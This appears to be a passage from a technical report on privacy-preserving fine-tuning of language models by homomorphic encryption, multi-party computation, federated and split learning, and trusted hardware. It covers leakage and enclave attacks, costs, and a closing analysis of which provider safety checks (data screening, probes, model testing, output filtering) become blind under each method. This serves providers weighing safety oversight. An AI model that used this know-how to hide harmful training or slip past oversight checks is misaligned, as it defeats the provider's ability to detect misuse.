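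FELID leaves out the three tasks where Rho's encrypted model lost the most compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Rho's model lost 11 points on judging whether sentences are grammatical, 8 on the sentiment of film reviews, and 5 on matching questions to answers. On the three tasks FELID kept, it lost less than two points or gained slightly. Zhang and colleagues left out the harder tasks because they take too long to run, not because of the scores, but FELID's losses may be larger on those tasks.

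Neither team fine-tuned a model that writes text. Zhang and colleagues argue that two layers are enough to test their methods, since they contain every kind of operation in a deeper model and the running time simply grows with the number of layers. This argument is good for speed but weaker for accuracy, because approximation errors can build up from one layer to the next.

### What the encryption protects, and from whom

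Both Rho and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from what it sees. Their systems protect the client's training examples and later prompts from such a server by encrypting them and everything computed from them, including the gradients and the adapter. The server can still see how much data arrives and how many training steps it runs.

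A dishonest server still couldn't read the data, but it could skip half the training steps or use a cheaper base model. Homomorphic encryption deliberately lets the server turn one ciphertext into another, so nothing in a ciphertext shows that the server did the right calculation. The client would find out about the cheating only if the results were noticeably bad.

Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed in 2021 that CKKS can leak the secret key if the client shares its decrypted results. In the small example, suppose the client tells the server that (201, 612) decrypts to exactly 205. The server then knows that 201·s = 612 − 205 = 407 mod 1000, and the only solution is s = 7. If the client reveals only the rounded answer, 2, the error stays hidden, so the server has only a noisy equation for s. CKKS normally leaves the error in the decrypted result, so the client should round the result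 or add fresh noise before sharing it.

The provider's weights are less well protected. Rho's system keeps them on the server, but Rho and colleagues say that this is not cryptographic protection and that they don't address model theft. Ordinary hosted models have a similar problem. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a production language model by querying its public interface.

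The errors added during encryption can also leak the server's secret weights to the client. In the small example, the client knows that its two errors were 2 and −1, and it finds an error of 5 in the answer. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, the client knows that 2w₁ − w₂ = 5. The answer itself gives 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 2, provided the weights are small enough that nothing wrapped around. The client can solve these two equations to get w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, so a single reply reveals both weights. A server can prevent this by adding a large random error of its own before it replies, and a provider with a closed model would need to do so.

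In both papers the party under suspicion is the provider. Neither considers a client who uses the encryption to hide harmful training data.

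## What do secret sharing, federated learning and trusted hardware hide instead?

With homomorphic encryption, one server does all the computing and the client alone holds the key. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) splits the data between several parties so that no single party has it. In federated and split learning, the client keeps its data and sends numbers computed from it to the provider. A trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts the data inside protected hardware. These methods also differ in who ends up with the trained weights, which matters to a provider that wants to test the weights.

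### Splitting a number into shares

MPC often starts with additive secret sharing. To split the number 3 between parties A and B, the client picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 617, and gives it to A. B gets 3 − 617 = −614, which is 386 mod 1000. The two shares add up to 1003, which is 3 mod 1000. Each share by itself is a random number, so, unlike with a ciphertext, neither A nor B could learn anything about the original number from their own share, even with unlimited computing power.

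Suppose the client splits 4 the same way, into 250 and 754. To add the two hidden numbers, A computes 617 + 250 = 867 and B computes 386 + 754 = 1140, which wraps around to 140. Together these make 1007, which wraps around to 7. To multiply a hidden number by one that both parties know, such as a public model weight, each party multiplies its own share by the known number. Neither operation requires the parties to exchange messages.

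A and B can't multiply two hidden numbers by each working only on their own shares. If A holds x₁ and y₁ and B holds x₂ and y₂, the product (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) includes x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, and neither party has both factors of either term. In the usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, a third party called the dealer picks random numbers a and b in advance, computes c = ab, and gives A and B shares of all three.

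Let a = 20, b = 11 and c = 220. To multiply x = 3 by y = 4, A and B send each other their shares of x − a and y − b, and learn that d = x − a = −17 and e = y − b = −7. Since a and b are random and neither party knows them, d and e give away nothing about x and y. But x = a + d and y = b + e, so

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e = 220 − 187 − 140 + 119 = 12

A and B both know d and e, so each can work out its share of the answer alone. They need a new set of random numbers for every multiplication. If they used a = 20 again for another hidden number, the two values of d would reveal the difference between the hidden numbers.

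The parties can send the messages for thousands of multiplications together, but only if none depends on the result of another. A deep network therefore needs many exchanges in a row.

All of this fails if the wrong parties collude. If a client hires two companies to train on its shares, they can recover the data by pooling those shares. When the two parties are the client and the provider, the provider could collude with the dealer. The dealer knows that a = 20, and the provider has seen that x − a = −17, so together they can work out that x = 3.

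### Fine-tuning on shares

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *VeilTune* what appears to be the first system that fine-tunes a pretrained language model with the whole training step, including the backward pass, in MPC. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with 24 layers, to classify text. The base model is public, but the provider wants to hide its adapter, which sits in the last eight layers, from the client. The client wants to hide its examples from the provider.

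1. The client runs its text through the first 16 layers on its own machine, since these have no adapter.
2. It splits the resulting activations and the correct labels into shares. The provider does the same with its starting adapter.
3. Client and provider together compute the forward pass, the gradients and the weight update, all on shares. A dealer supplies the random numbers.
4. After 100 to 150 steps, the client sends the provider its share of the adapter. The provider adds its own share and has the finished adapter in readable form.

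The arithmetic is the same as in the small example, except that VeilTune multiplies each real number by 2¹⁶, rounds it, and works mod 2⁶⁴.

MPC can also compare hidden numbers by converting them into shares of their individual bits. VeilTune can therefore keep softmax, including the search for the largest score, which the homomorphic systems avoided in their attention layers. But this takes many rounds of messages, about 1,200 for a training step on the shortest of the four tasks, not counting the final weight update.

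Multiplying two scaled numbers gives a result with too many digits, so each party trims its own share independently. This occasionally produces an error of about 2³². Such errors ruin about 10% of steps on the task with the shortest texts and half on the task with the longest. A ruined gradient typically has entries around ten million, while normal entries are about one or smaller, so the two parties use their shares to check whether any entry exceeds 10. They then multiply the update by a hidden bit, which is 0 if an entry exceeds 10 and 1 otherwise. A ruined step therefore leaves the model unchanged, and neither party learns which steps were ruined.

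The finished classifiers averaged 82.2% accuracy on the four tasks, against 83.2% for ordinary training of the same adapter. On the hardest task, keeping the ruined steps instead of skipping them reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to guessing.

During training, the provider sees no examples, gradients or loss, but it learns how many tokens each example has. At the end it has an adapter that it can run and test, whereas in Rho's homomorphic system the adapter stays encrypted under the client's key. The provider could prompt the adapter to extract training examples that the adapter has memorized, an attack that Xie and colleagues leave out of scope.

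Like the homomorphic systems, VeilTune assumes honest-but-curious parties. If one party added 1 to its share, the hidden number would change by 1, and the other party could not detect it. Stricter protocols can detect such changes, but they add overhead.

VeilTune wouldn't suit a provider with a closed model, because the client needs the first 16 layers. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) describes an earlier system that aims to hide the developer's whole model as well as the client's data. It avoids the backward pass by trying many variations of a learned prompt and seeing which work best. This requires showing the client the model's raw scores for the client's own inputs. Xie and colleagues found that a client can use such scores to copy a provider's adapter quite closely if it adds some public sentences to its batches as extra queries.

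### Federated learning

In federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, each participant trains a shared model on its own data. Suppose three hospitals want to train one adapter together. A central server sends each of them the current version. Each hospital trains it for a few steps on its own records and returns only the change in the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the adapter and starts another round. The records never leave the hospitals, and everyone ends up with the finished adapter.

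Each hospital needs a copy of the base model, so a provider with a closed model would have to hand over its weights. Offsite-Tuning is a compromise in which the client trains the adapter on a compressed copy of the model.

The server can read the updates but not the records. The updates are built from gradients, which leak information about the examples, as the formulas for LoRA showed. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues recovered images and text from gradients by starting with random inputs and adjusting them until they produced the same gradients. In 2024 Ivo Petrov and colleagues recovered text exactly from batches of up to 128 examples. Text is easier to recover because each token comes from a fixed list, so an attacker can test the candidates.

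Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server and shows it only their sum. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the best-known version in 2017. Suppose the updates from hospitals A, B and C are single numbers, 5, 2 and 4. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The masks are 70 for A and B, 31 for A and C, and 58 for B and C.

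| Hospital | Calculation | Sends (mod 1000 replaced by mod 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 70 + 31 | 6 |
| B | 2 − 70 + 58 | 90 |
| C | 4 − 31 − 58 | 15 |

The server adds 6, 90 and 15 and gets 111, which is 11 mod 100. This equals 5 + 2 + 4 because the masks cancel out, though the numbers the server received look random.

If C disconnects before sending anything, its masks don't cancel. The hospitals therefore give one another secret shares of the seeds that generate the masks, so that enough of the remaining hospitals can help the server remove C's. But if A and B both collude with the server, they can tell it the masks 31 and 58, and it can work out C's update.

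An ordinary fine-tuning job has only one client, so the sum is that client's update and secure aggregation hides nothing. *PriFFT* (2025) combines federated fine-tuning with MPC. The clients and the server hold the model's inputs and parameters as secret shares, so the server doesn't have readable updates.

### Split learning

Split learning cuts the model in two. The client runs the first few layers on its own data and sends the activations at the cut to the provider. The provider runs the remaining layers and sends back the gradient at the cut, which the client uses to train its layers. In one common variant the client also keeps the last layers, so the correct answers never leave its machine. Each side ends up with the trained weights for its own layers, so the provider can keep most of a closed model to itself, which it can't do in federated learning.

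The main weakness is that the activations can reveal the client's text. In a model that writes text from left to right, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. A provider that knows the weights of the client's layers can therefore try every possible first token until one gives the activation it received, then do the same for each later token in turn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 100 tokens takes at most 5 million trials, whereas guessing the whole text at once could take up to 50,000¹⁰⁰. Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can recover the exact input this way.

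If the client trains its own layers, the provider no longer knows their exact weights, but a lightly tuned layer will usually still give activations similar to the original's. The client could add noise, which would reduce quality to some extent, or encrypt the activations, which would be similar to Zama's interactive design.

Information also leaks from the provider to the client. Xie and colleagues attacked a split-learning system called SAP, in which the client sees the activations that come out of the provider's layers. Using one batch of 32 film-review sentiment examples, the client could build a copy of the provider's adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. That figure overstates the leak somewhat, because sentiment is an easy task and even a model that the client trained alone would agree with the provider's most of the time. On the hardest task, the client's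 own model agreed at most 72.4% of the time, while the copies from the three systems they attacked agreed 83% to 93% of the time.

### How trusted hardware works

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, prevents this. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, on Schneier on Security, explains that a TEE separates whoever runs the chip, such as a cloud company, from whoever secures it, such as Intel, and from whoever controls the data.

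Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes three parties that do not trust one another. The model owner wants to hide its weights, the data owner wants to hide its prompts and answers, and the host, which runs the machines, wants to assure both that it can read neither. The report covers only the use of a finished model, but the same roles apply to fine-tuning. The client is the data owner, and the provider is the model owner and sometimes also the host. It is less clear who owns the adapter, since it comes from the provider's model and the client's data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an organization that adapts a base model to its own data may count as the model owner.

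**Isolation.** The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and prevents all other software on the machine from reading it, including the hypervisor, which divides one physical server into several virtual machines. The processor also turns off debugging tools, which would otherwise let the operator pause the program and inspect its data. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way.

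Language models train on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the client's data must travel between the two. With a GPU that supports protected memory, such as Nvidia's H100, the program in the main enclave decrypts the data, re-encrypts it for the GPU and sends it across. The GPU then decrypts it in its own protected memory.

Other accelerators have no such feature, so the data crosses the link unencrypted. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes early research on a design for these accelerators. A small, carefully reviewed program decrypts the data and passes it to the accelerator, while the rest of the server's software handles only ciphertext. Anthropic would rely on its compute providers for the physical security of the data center and for the hypervisor.

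Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of exactly which code a TEE is running. In fine-tuning, the client would need this evidence to check that it is talking to a real TEE running the right program.

1. The host starts the enclave. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each piece of software it loads, including the training program.
2. The enclave generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
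3. The hardware signs a document that contains the hashes and the enclave's public key.
4. The client checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the program it expects.
5. If everything matches, the client encrypts its data key with the enclave's public key and sends it. The enclave can now decrypt the training file.

The document has to include the public key. Otherwise the host could show the client a genuine attestation and then substitute its own key.

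**Client-held keys.** Until the last step, the host has only ciphertext, but it matters where the client keeps its data key. Many companies use their cloud provider's key service, with a rule that releases the key only to an approved enclave. An administrator who can edit the rule, or an intruder who takes over the administrator's account, can release the key to anyone. Clients can avoid this by running their own key server, but then they have to secure it and check the attestations correctly.

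A provider can protect its weights in the same way and release the key only to an approved enclave. The client and provider could then train a closed model on private data without revealing the data or the weights to each other, as long as both trust the program in the enclave.

That trust has to come from reading the code. Attestation shows which program is running, but if the client had approved the hash of a program that sent every training example to the provider, that program would also pass the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that every party be able to audit the source. The parties also have to check that the running program was built from that source. The simplest way is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and can compare hashes.

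### Silo, a private fine-tuning service

Workshop Labs sells a private fine-tuning service called Silo. It runs on enclaves from Tinfoil, a company that specializes in them, so Workshop Labs is the provider and Tinfoil is the host. The base models are open-weight, so the service mainly has to protect the client's data and the model trained on it.

According to Tinfoil (2026), the client encrypts its training data so that only the enclave can read it, fine-tuning runs inside the enclave, and the resulting weights never leave. Workshop Labs also runs its login system and the servers for the finished models in enclaves. Neither company can read the examples or copy the weights. But the program inside the enclave works on readable data, as in ordinary training, so it doesn't need a modified model or polynomial approximations.

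Tinfoil's platform uses Intel or AMD processors and up to eight Nvidia GPUs per enclave. By default, Tinfoil's customers, such as Workshop Labs, can't log in to their own running enclaves. Each new version of a program creates an entry in a public log. Tinfoil's client software checks the attestation against that log on every connection and proceeds only if they match. A provider therefore can't give one client a special version of the program without leaving a public record.

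A program can be in the log without anybody having read its code. Tinfoil's own software is open source, but customers can keep their programs private. A client can then confirm that the program is the one in the log without knowing what it does. Rudolf Laine, co-founder of Workshop Labs, praises Tinfoil for allowing fast updates, which help engineers but also give reviewers more versions to read.

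Tinfoil criticizes the large cloud companies for building enclaves that still depend on the cloud company. Microsoft's Azure, for example, verifies attestations through a service that Microsoft runs. Tinfoil competes with these companies, but the criticism is fair, because a client that wants protection from the host shouldn't have to rely on the host to confirm that the enclave is genuine.

### What the client has to trust

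The security of homomorphic encryption depends on the assumption that its noisy equations are hard to solve, which cryptographers anywhere can test. The client doesn't need to know anything about the server's hardware, but it does need correct encryption software and a safe place for its key.

A TEE requires trust in more people. The chip maker must have designed the isolation correctly and must keep its signing keys secret, since anyone who stole them could forge attestations. The firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, must be free of serious flaws, and somebody competent must have reviewed the program in the enclave. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds network operators and abuse-monitoring systems to the list, and argues that these services therefore can't match the guarantees of end-to-end encryption.

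| Method | Who can read the examples | Who can read the updates | Who gets the final weights | What the secrecy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE, without the client's help | Client | Nobody without the client's key | Server, encrypted under the client's key | A mathematical assumption |
| MPC, as in VeilTune | Client | Nobody | Provider | A dealer that doesn't collude |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Each client, its own | Server, only the sum | Server and all clients | Enough clients that don't collude with the server |
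| Split learning | Client, and often the provider by reconstruction | Each side, for its own layers | Each side, its own layers | The provider not attempting reconstruction |
| TEE, as in Silo | Client and the program in the enclave | The program in the enclave | The program in the enclave | Chip maker, firmware and code reviewers |

### Attacks on trusted hardware in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have repeatedly broken this hardware in the past two years. Some of the attacks require physical access to the server. In 2025 two teams published WireTap and Battering RAM, which use a device placed between the processor and its memory. Both worked only on older DDR4 memory. In October 2025 a third attack, TEE.fail, extended the approach to DDR5 and therefore to the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on those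 enclaves.

Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the research does not change the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason.

How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the machine. A provider that rents enclaves in another company's data center would need that company's help, or would have to break in, to attach a device to the memory. A provider that owns the servers can attach one at any time, and the provider is the party the client wants to keep out. That client is still relying on the provider's honesty, although cheating takes more effort than opening an unprotected file.

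Other attacks need only software. Fabricked, a 2026 attack, exploits how AMD's processors set up memory routing at startup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, a malicious host can use it to read and change an enclave's memory and to forge attestations, with a 100% success rate. Forged attestations are especially serious because they could trick a client into sending its key to an unprotected server.

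AMD fixes some software flaws. It rated StackWarp, which researchers disclosed in January 2026, as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server chips had been available since July 2025. The Hacker News reported that AMD issued fixes dated August 12, 2026, for two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, but planned to send server makers the wider firmware updates only in November and December. DDRop, which affects both Intel's and AMD's enclaves, followed in September.

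Side-channel attacks infer the contents of protected memory from signs such as timing or which parts of memory a program uses, without reading the contents directly. TDXRay, a research tool, lets a host trace an Intel enclave's memory accesses down to individual pages (the blocks in which a computer manages memory) and even smaller units.

Seeing which memory pages a program reads could expose training text. A model turns each token into a vector by looking up a row in its embedding table. A row of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up 8,192 bytes, or two standard pages. A host that saw which pages the program read could therefore work out the tokens, provided the lookup ran on the main processor rather than the GPU.

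AMD says in *TDXRay* that the techniques are already known and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. It advises developers to write programs whose timing doesn't depend on secret data. Whoever writes the training program is therefore responsible for closing the leak, and the client's reviewers also have to check for it.

Attestations normally include the firmware version, so a client can refuse to send its key to a machine that lacks the latest fixes. This check doesn't help against flaws the manufacturer doesn't intend to fix, or against a host that can forge the attestation.

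## How slow and costly is each method today?

Training inside a TEE takes roughly 10% to 50% longer than ordinary training, even for models with tens of billions of weights. MPC takes hours to train a small text classifier on a few dozen sentences. FHE takes days to train a smaller classifier on a few thousand.

Zhang and colleagues timed FELID, the FHE system in which the server works alone, and reran the earlier method from Rho's team on the same hardware. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for Zama's interactive design, in which the client helps at every layer. Xie and colleagues give the best-documented timings for MPC, from their tests of VeilTune. Two confidential computing companies have measured TEEs. Tinfoil published its results in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference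 and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), and Confidential.ai published its results in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

| Method | Measured by | Model | Hardware | Examples per step | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE, server alone (FELID) | Zhang and colleagues | 2-layer BERT, adapters | One H200 GPU | 16 texts of 128 tokens | 650.6 s |
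| FHE, server alone (Rho's method) | Zhang and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | 5,238 s |
| FHE, with the client's help | Frery and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, adapters | One RTX 4060 laptop GPU | 1 text of 16 tokens | 3,458 s |
| MPC, fast local network | Xie and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, adapters | Two servers with an A100 GPU each | 32 texts of about 17 tokens | 59.6 s |
| MPC, slower network | Xie and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | 664 s |
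| TEE | Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, adapters | Eight B300 GPUs | Not comparable | 42% longer than without a TEE |
| TEE | Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, adapters | Eight H200 GPUs | Not comparable | 48% longer |
| TEE | Asad and Grunseid | 41-billion-weight model, all weights | Eight B200 GPUs | Not comparable | 13% longer |

Verma and Drean report their results as lost throughput, the drop in tokens processed per second. With a 29.7% loss, the same job takes 1/0.703, or 1.42, times as long.

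### Trusted hardware

A GPU in a TEE computes at almost full speed, because the data sits unencrypted in the GPU's own protected memory. The delays come from communication between chips. The main processor sends the GPU hundreds or thousands of instructions in each training step, and in confidential mode each takes a slower, encrypted route. On Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia chips, Verma and Drean found that issuing an instruction took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4. GPUs that share a large model must also exchange intermediate results, and Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown they measured in training to encrypting this traffic.

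A TEE slows fine-tuning with adapters more than it slows full fine-tuning, which retrains all the weights. Full fine-tuning of Verma and Drean's two models took only 22% and 27% longer in a TEE. Adapters reduce the arithmetic in each step but leave most of the coordination between chips, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of each step. Similarly, when Asad and Grunseid sped up the arithmetic by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, the slowdown rose from 13% to 24%.

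Workshop Labs reports a much smaller overhead for Silo, under 10%, or 11 extra minutes on a 2-hour run. At Verma and Drean's rates for adapters, the same run would take 51 to 57 extra minutes. The discrepancy is odd, since Silo runs on Tinfoil's platform. Silo's run may have used a larger model or bigger batches, which would spread the fixed delays over more arithmetic. Verma and Drean also based each result on only one run with the TEE and one without. A provider planning a service that uses adapters should probably assume the higher figure until it has measured its own workload.

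Even then, the extra cost is modest. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, a job that takes two hours on eight GPUs outside a TEE costs $64, compared with about $91 inside one. Running the finished model in a TEE adds less overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports far larger slowdowns when four GPUs each held a full copy of a model and combined their gradients at every step. Steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. The GPUs sent their gradients in many small messages and had to encrypt and authenticate each one. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to 3.03 times.

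These numbers are probably a poor guide to current hardware. Verma and Drean found only one earlier paper with measurements on several GPUs of the previous generation, probably this one, and noted that it used emulated drivers. Adapters would also shrink the messages between GPUs, which would need to combine only the adapter's gradients.

Asad and Grunseid tested a single machine with eight GPUs. They expect training across several machines to be harder, because confidential mode blocks the usual direct route between a GPU and the network, but they did not measure it.

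### Multi-party computation

VeilTune's speed depends mostly on the network. In each step on the shortest task, each party exchanges 25.9 GB with the other, more than half of it to compute one non-linear function, GELU. Xie and colleagues tested it on a fast network, with 3 gigabits per second and a 0.8-millisecond delay, and on a slower one, with 200 megabits per second and a 40-millisecond delay. The same GPUs took 11 times as long on the slower network, which is closer to what a client and a distant provider would have.

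A complete run of 150 steps takes 2.5 hours and 3.9 TB of traffic on the fast network, or 27.7 hours on the slow one. This run trains repeatedly on the same 32 sentences. For the task with the longest texts, about 100 tokens each, a run takes 11.8 hours on the fast network and more than five days on the slow one. These times exclude the dealer's preparation of random numbers, which adds about a quarter to the traffic but can happen in advance.

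VeilTune is still much faster than earlier systems. *SecP-Tuning* reports 65.9 hours for retraining all of the same model's weights under MPC on the shortest task, and 8.8 hours for its own method, which trains only a prompt. One step of full retraining on 512-token texts moves 970 GB. The paper gives that step's total time as just under 11 minutes, but the times it lists for the three parts add up to about 13 minutes.

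*PriFFT* reports surprisingly short times for one pass over the MRPC paraphrase task, at 1.87 minutes with a smaller model, or 4.60 minutes with a more careful way of truncating numbers. The faster version takes about one-sixtieth of VeilTune's time per example. This gap suggests that the two systems do different amounts of the work under MPC, so PriFFT's figures aren't a reliable guide to typical times.

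### Homomorphic encryption

Frery and colleagues' step of 57 minutes and 38 seconds works out at about 216 seconds per token. Suppose a client has 50 examples, the number OpenAI recommends starting with, and each is 200 tokens long. One pass through them on the same laptop GPU would take

50 × 200 × 216 s = 2,160,000 s = 600 hours = 25 days

Frery and colleagues ran only five training steps with encryption, and the loss followed the unencrypted version almost exactly. They ran their full test of 2,500 steps without encryption, using the same rounding to 8-bit numbers. With encryption, the full test would have taken 100 days even at 16 tokens per step.

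Using the model afterwards is slow too. Frery and colleagues estimate that a forward pass would take about half as long as a training step, so generating a 100-token answer would take about three hours.

FELID is faster per token, but its model is tiny and runs on a data-center GPU. MRPC has 3,668 training examples, which make 230 batches of up to 16. One pass takes

230 × 650.6 s = 149,638 s ≈ 41.6 hours ≈ 1.7 days

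Zhang and colleagues made five passes in their accuracy tests. At this speed, five passes would take 8.7 days and cost about $830 at $4 an hour. The earlier method would take 70 days. Once the client has its classifier, classifying each batch of 16 texts takes about six minutes.

FELID's eightfold speedup came mostly from matrix multiplication, which fell from 3,806 seconds per step to 232. Bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext, fell only from 1,094 seconds to 407 and now takes up more than 60% of each step's time. Even if matrix multiplication took no time, a step would still last about 419 seconds, so another eightfold speedup would have to come mainly from faster or less frequent bootstrapping.

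### What more hardware would change

Frery and colleagues project that S servers would cut the time per token to 216/S seconds. They have not measured this, but the projection is plausible because the server multiplies each token's vectors by the weights independently. At that rate, the 25-day job would take about a day with 25 GPUs.

Extra GPUs would shorten the wait but not lower the bill, because the job would still use 600 GPU-hours. A data-center GPU should lower both, but Frery and colleagues measured all their timings on the laptop.

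Network speed matters more as the servers get faster. Going by the published ciphertext sizes, client and server exchange on the order of 10 MB per token, or 100 GB for the whole job. Almost any connection could carry that over 25 days, but the client would need more than 200 megabits per second to finish in an hour.

Some of the work also has to happen in order, because each layer needs the output of the layer below and each training step needs the weights from the step before. In FELID, the activations for one batch fill 48 ciphertexts at each layer, so dozens of GPUs could refresh them at the same time. But they would still have to complete the 230 updates one after another.

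Special-purpose chips could reduce the total work as well as the wait. In 2022 Nikola Samardzic and colleagues designed one called CraterLake and estimated from simulations that it would run encrypted programs about 4,600 times as fast as a 32-core processor. Intel has since built one, Heracles, which it demonstrated in early 2026. Intel reported that the chip ran basic encrypted operations roughly 1,000 to 5,000 times as fast as one of its server processors.

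Both figures are speedups over an ordinary processor, and neither is for fine-tuning a language model. Wonkyung Jung and colleagues reported in 2021 that a GPU ran bootstrapping more than 100 times faster than an ordinary processor. A chip like Heracles might therefore be tens of times faster than the H200 that FELID used, rather than thousands.

### How much faster FHE would have to be

Suppose a client wants to fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model, the size of the larger one that Verma and Drean trained in a TEE, on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens. FELID takes 650.6 seconds for 2,048 tokens, or 0.32 seconds per token, and its two layers hold about 14 million weights. The larger model has about 5,000 times as many. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, one pass would take

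500,000 tokens × 0.32 s × 5,000 = 800,000,000 s ≈ 25 years

on one H200. To finish in a day, FHE would have to become about 9,000 times faster. A chip 50 times as fast as an H200 would still need six months.

This is only a rough estimate. Bootstrapping grows with the number of activations, not weights, so the true figure could be two or three times lower. But attention takes more computation on 500-token texts than on FELID's 128-token ones, and a model with 80 layers may need more precise approximations than one with two. Either way, the shortfall is a factor of thousands. Chrapek and colleagues similarly put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times.

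A provider could offer FHE today to a client who wants a small classifier and can wait a week or more for it. MPC could serve a client with a few dozen short examples and a fast connection to the provider. For a language model of commercial size, a provider could realistically offer only a TEE now. Chrapek and colleagues reached the same conclusion about running finished models, and Anthropic has judged homomorphic encryption too immature to run them at the scale and speed it needs.

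## Which checks stop working, and under which method?

A provider that has only ciphertexts can't tell a harmful dataset from a harmless one of the same size. This follows from the definition of secure encryption, so a better detector won't help. Whether the provider can still test the finished model and filter its answers depends mostly on who holds the key to the trained weights.

### Why a better detector wouldn't help

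Cryptographers define secrecy with a game, which grew out of work by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in 1982. An attacker chooses two messages of equal length, and the client encrypts one at random and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker, who can also encrypt anything else with the public key, guesses which message was encrypted. The encryption is secure if no attacker using a feasible amount of computation can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. Frery and colleagues assume this property for Zama's interactive design, and the FHE systems in which the server works alone also need it.

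Suppose a detector flags encrypted harmful datasets with probability p and encrypted harmless ones with probability f. An attacker could use it to play the game.

1. Choose a harmful dataset and a harmless one of the same size.
2. Receive the encryption of one of them.
3. Run the detector, and guess "harmful" if it raises a flag and "harmless" if it doesn't.

The guess is right with probability

½p + ½(1 − f) = ½ + (p − f)/2

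If half the datasets were harmful, a detector that caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones would be right 92.5% of the time. No detector can do that if the encryption is secure. It must flag harmful and harmless datasets at almost the same rate, so a detector that flags 90% of harmful datasets will also flag about 90% of harmless ones.

A real dataset fills many ciphertexts, and each gives the attacker another tiny chance of success. At worst these chances add up, so if the attacker's advantage on one ciphertext is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, its advantage on a million is at most about 2⁻⁸⁰.

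This holds for any detector that runs in a feasible amount of time, even an AI model far more capable than any that exists. It also holds if the detector uses everything the server computes during training. The attacker in the game may know the model's weights and have the public keys, so it could run the whole training job on the ciphertext before guessing. The encrypted loss, gradients and adapter therefore help a detector no more than the encrypted examples do.

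Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for VeilTune, their MPC system, where the provider ends up with a readable adapter. A program that has no access to the examples can produce a fake record of the training run that the provider could not tell from the real one. It needs only the starting adapter, the finished adapter and the layout of each example (its length and the position of the word to predict). A detector that used every message the provider received would therefore do no better than one that used only the two adapters and the layouts.

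The argument applies only partly to a TEE. Secrecy there also depends on the hardware and, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, on the cloud company's protection against physical attacks. The examples are readable inside the TEE, so an ordinary detector can run there.

The game also covers only messages of equal length. A provider can still see how much data arrives, how many training steps it runs and how long they take. In the interactive design, the client decides when to stop, so the number of steps may also depend on the data. VeilTune reveals the length of each example unless the parties pad all examples to a fixed length. The client can also choose to reveal more, such as a description of the data or the result of a check. Such metadata is useful, but ten harmful examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, and a job that small would not stand out by its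 size.

### Nine checks under five methods

In the table, "works" means the provider can read what the check needs. "Verdict" means a check could run on the hidden data, but the provider learns the result only if someone reveals it. "Blocked" means the provider has nothing to run the check on, even in encrypted form, or a person would have to read the hidden data. The federated column covers setups with several clients, and the TEE column covers services like Silo, where the weights stay in the enclave.

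| Check | Interactive encryption | FHE, server alone | MPC, as in VeilTune | Federated learning with secure aggregation | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the examples | Verdict | Verdict | Verdict | Blocked | Verdict |
| Matching known illegal material | Verdict | Verdict | Verdict | Blocked | Verdict |
| Human review | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Activation probes on the examples | Verdict | Verdict | Verdict | Blocked | Verdict |
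| Watching the loss and the adapter's gradients | Blocked | Verdict | Verdict | Works, on the sum only | Verdict |
| Testing the finished model | Blocked | Verdict | Works | Works | Verdict |
| Inspecting the trained weights | Blocked | Verdict | Works | Works | Verdict |
| Filtering later prompts and answers | Verdict | Verdict | Works | Blocked | Verdict |
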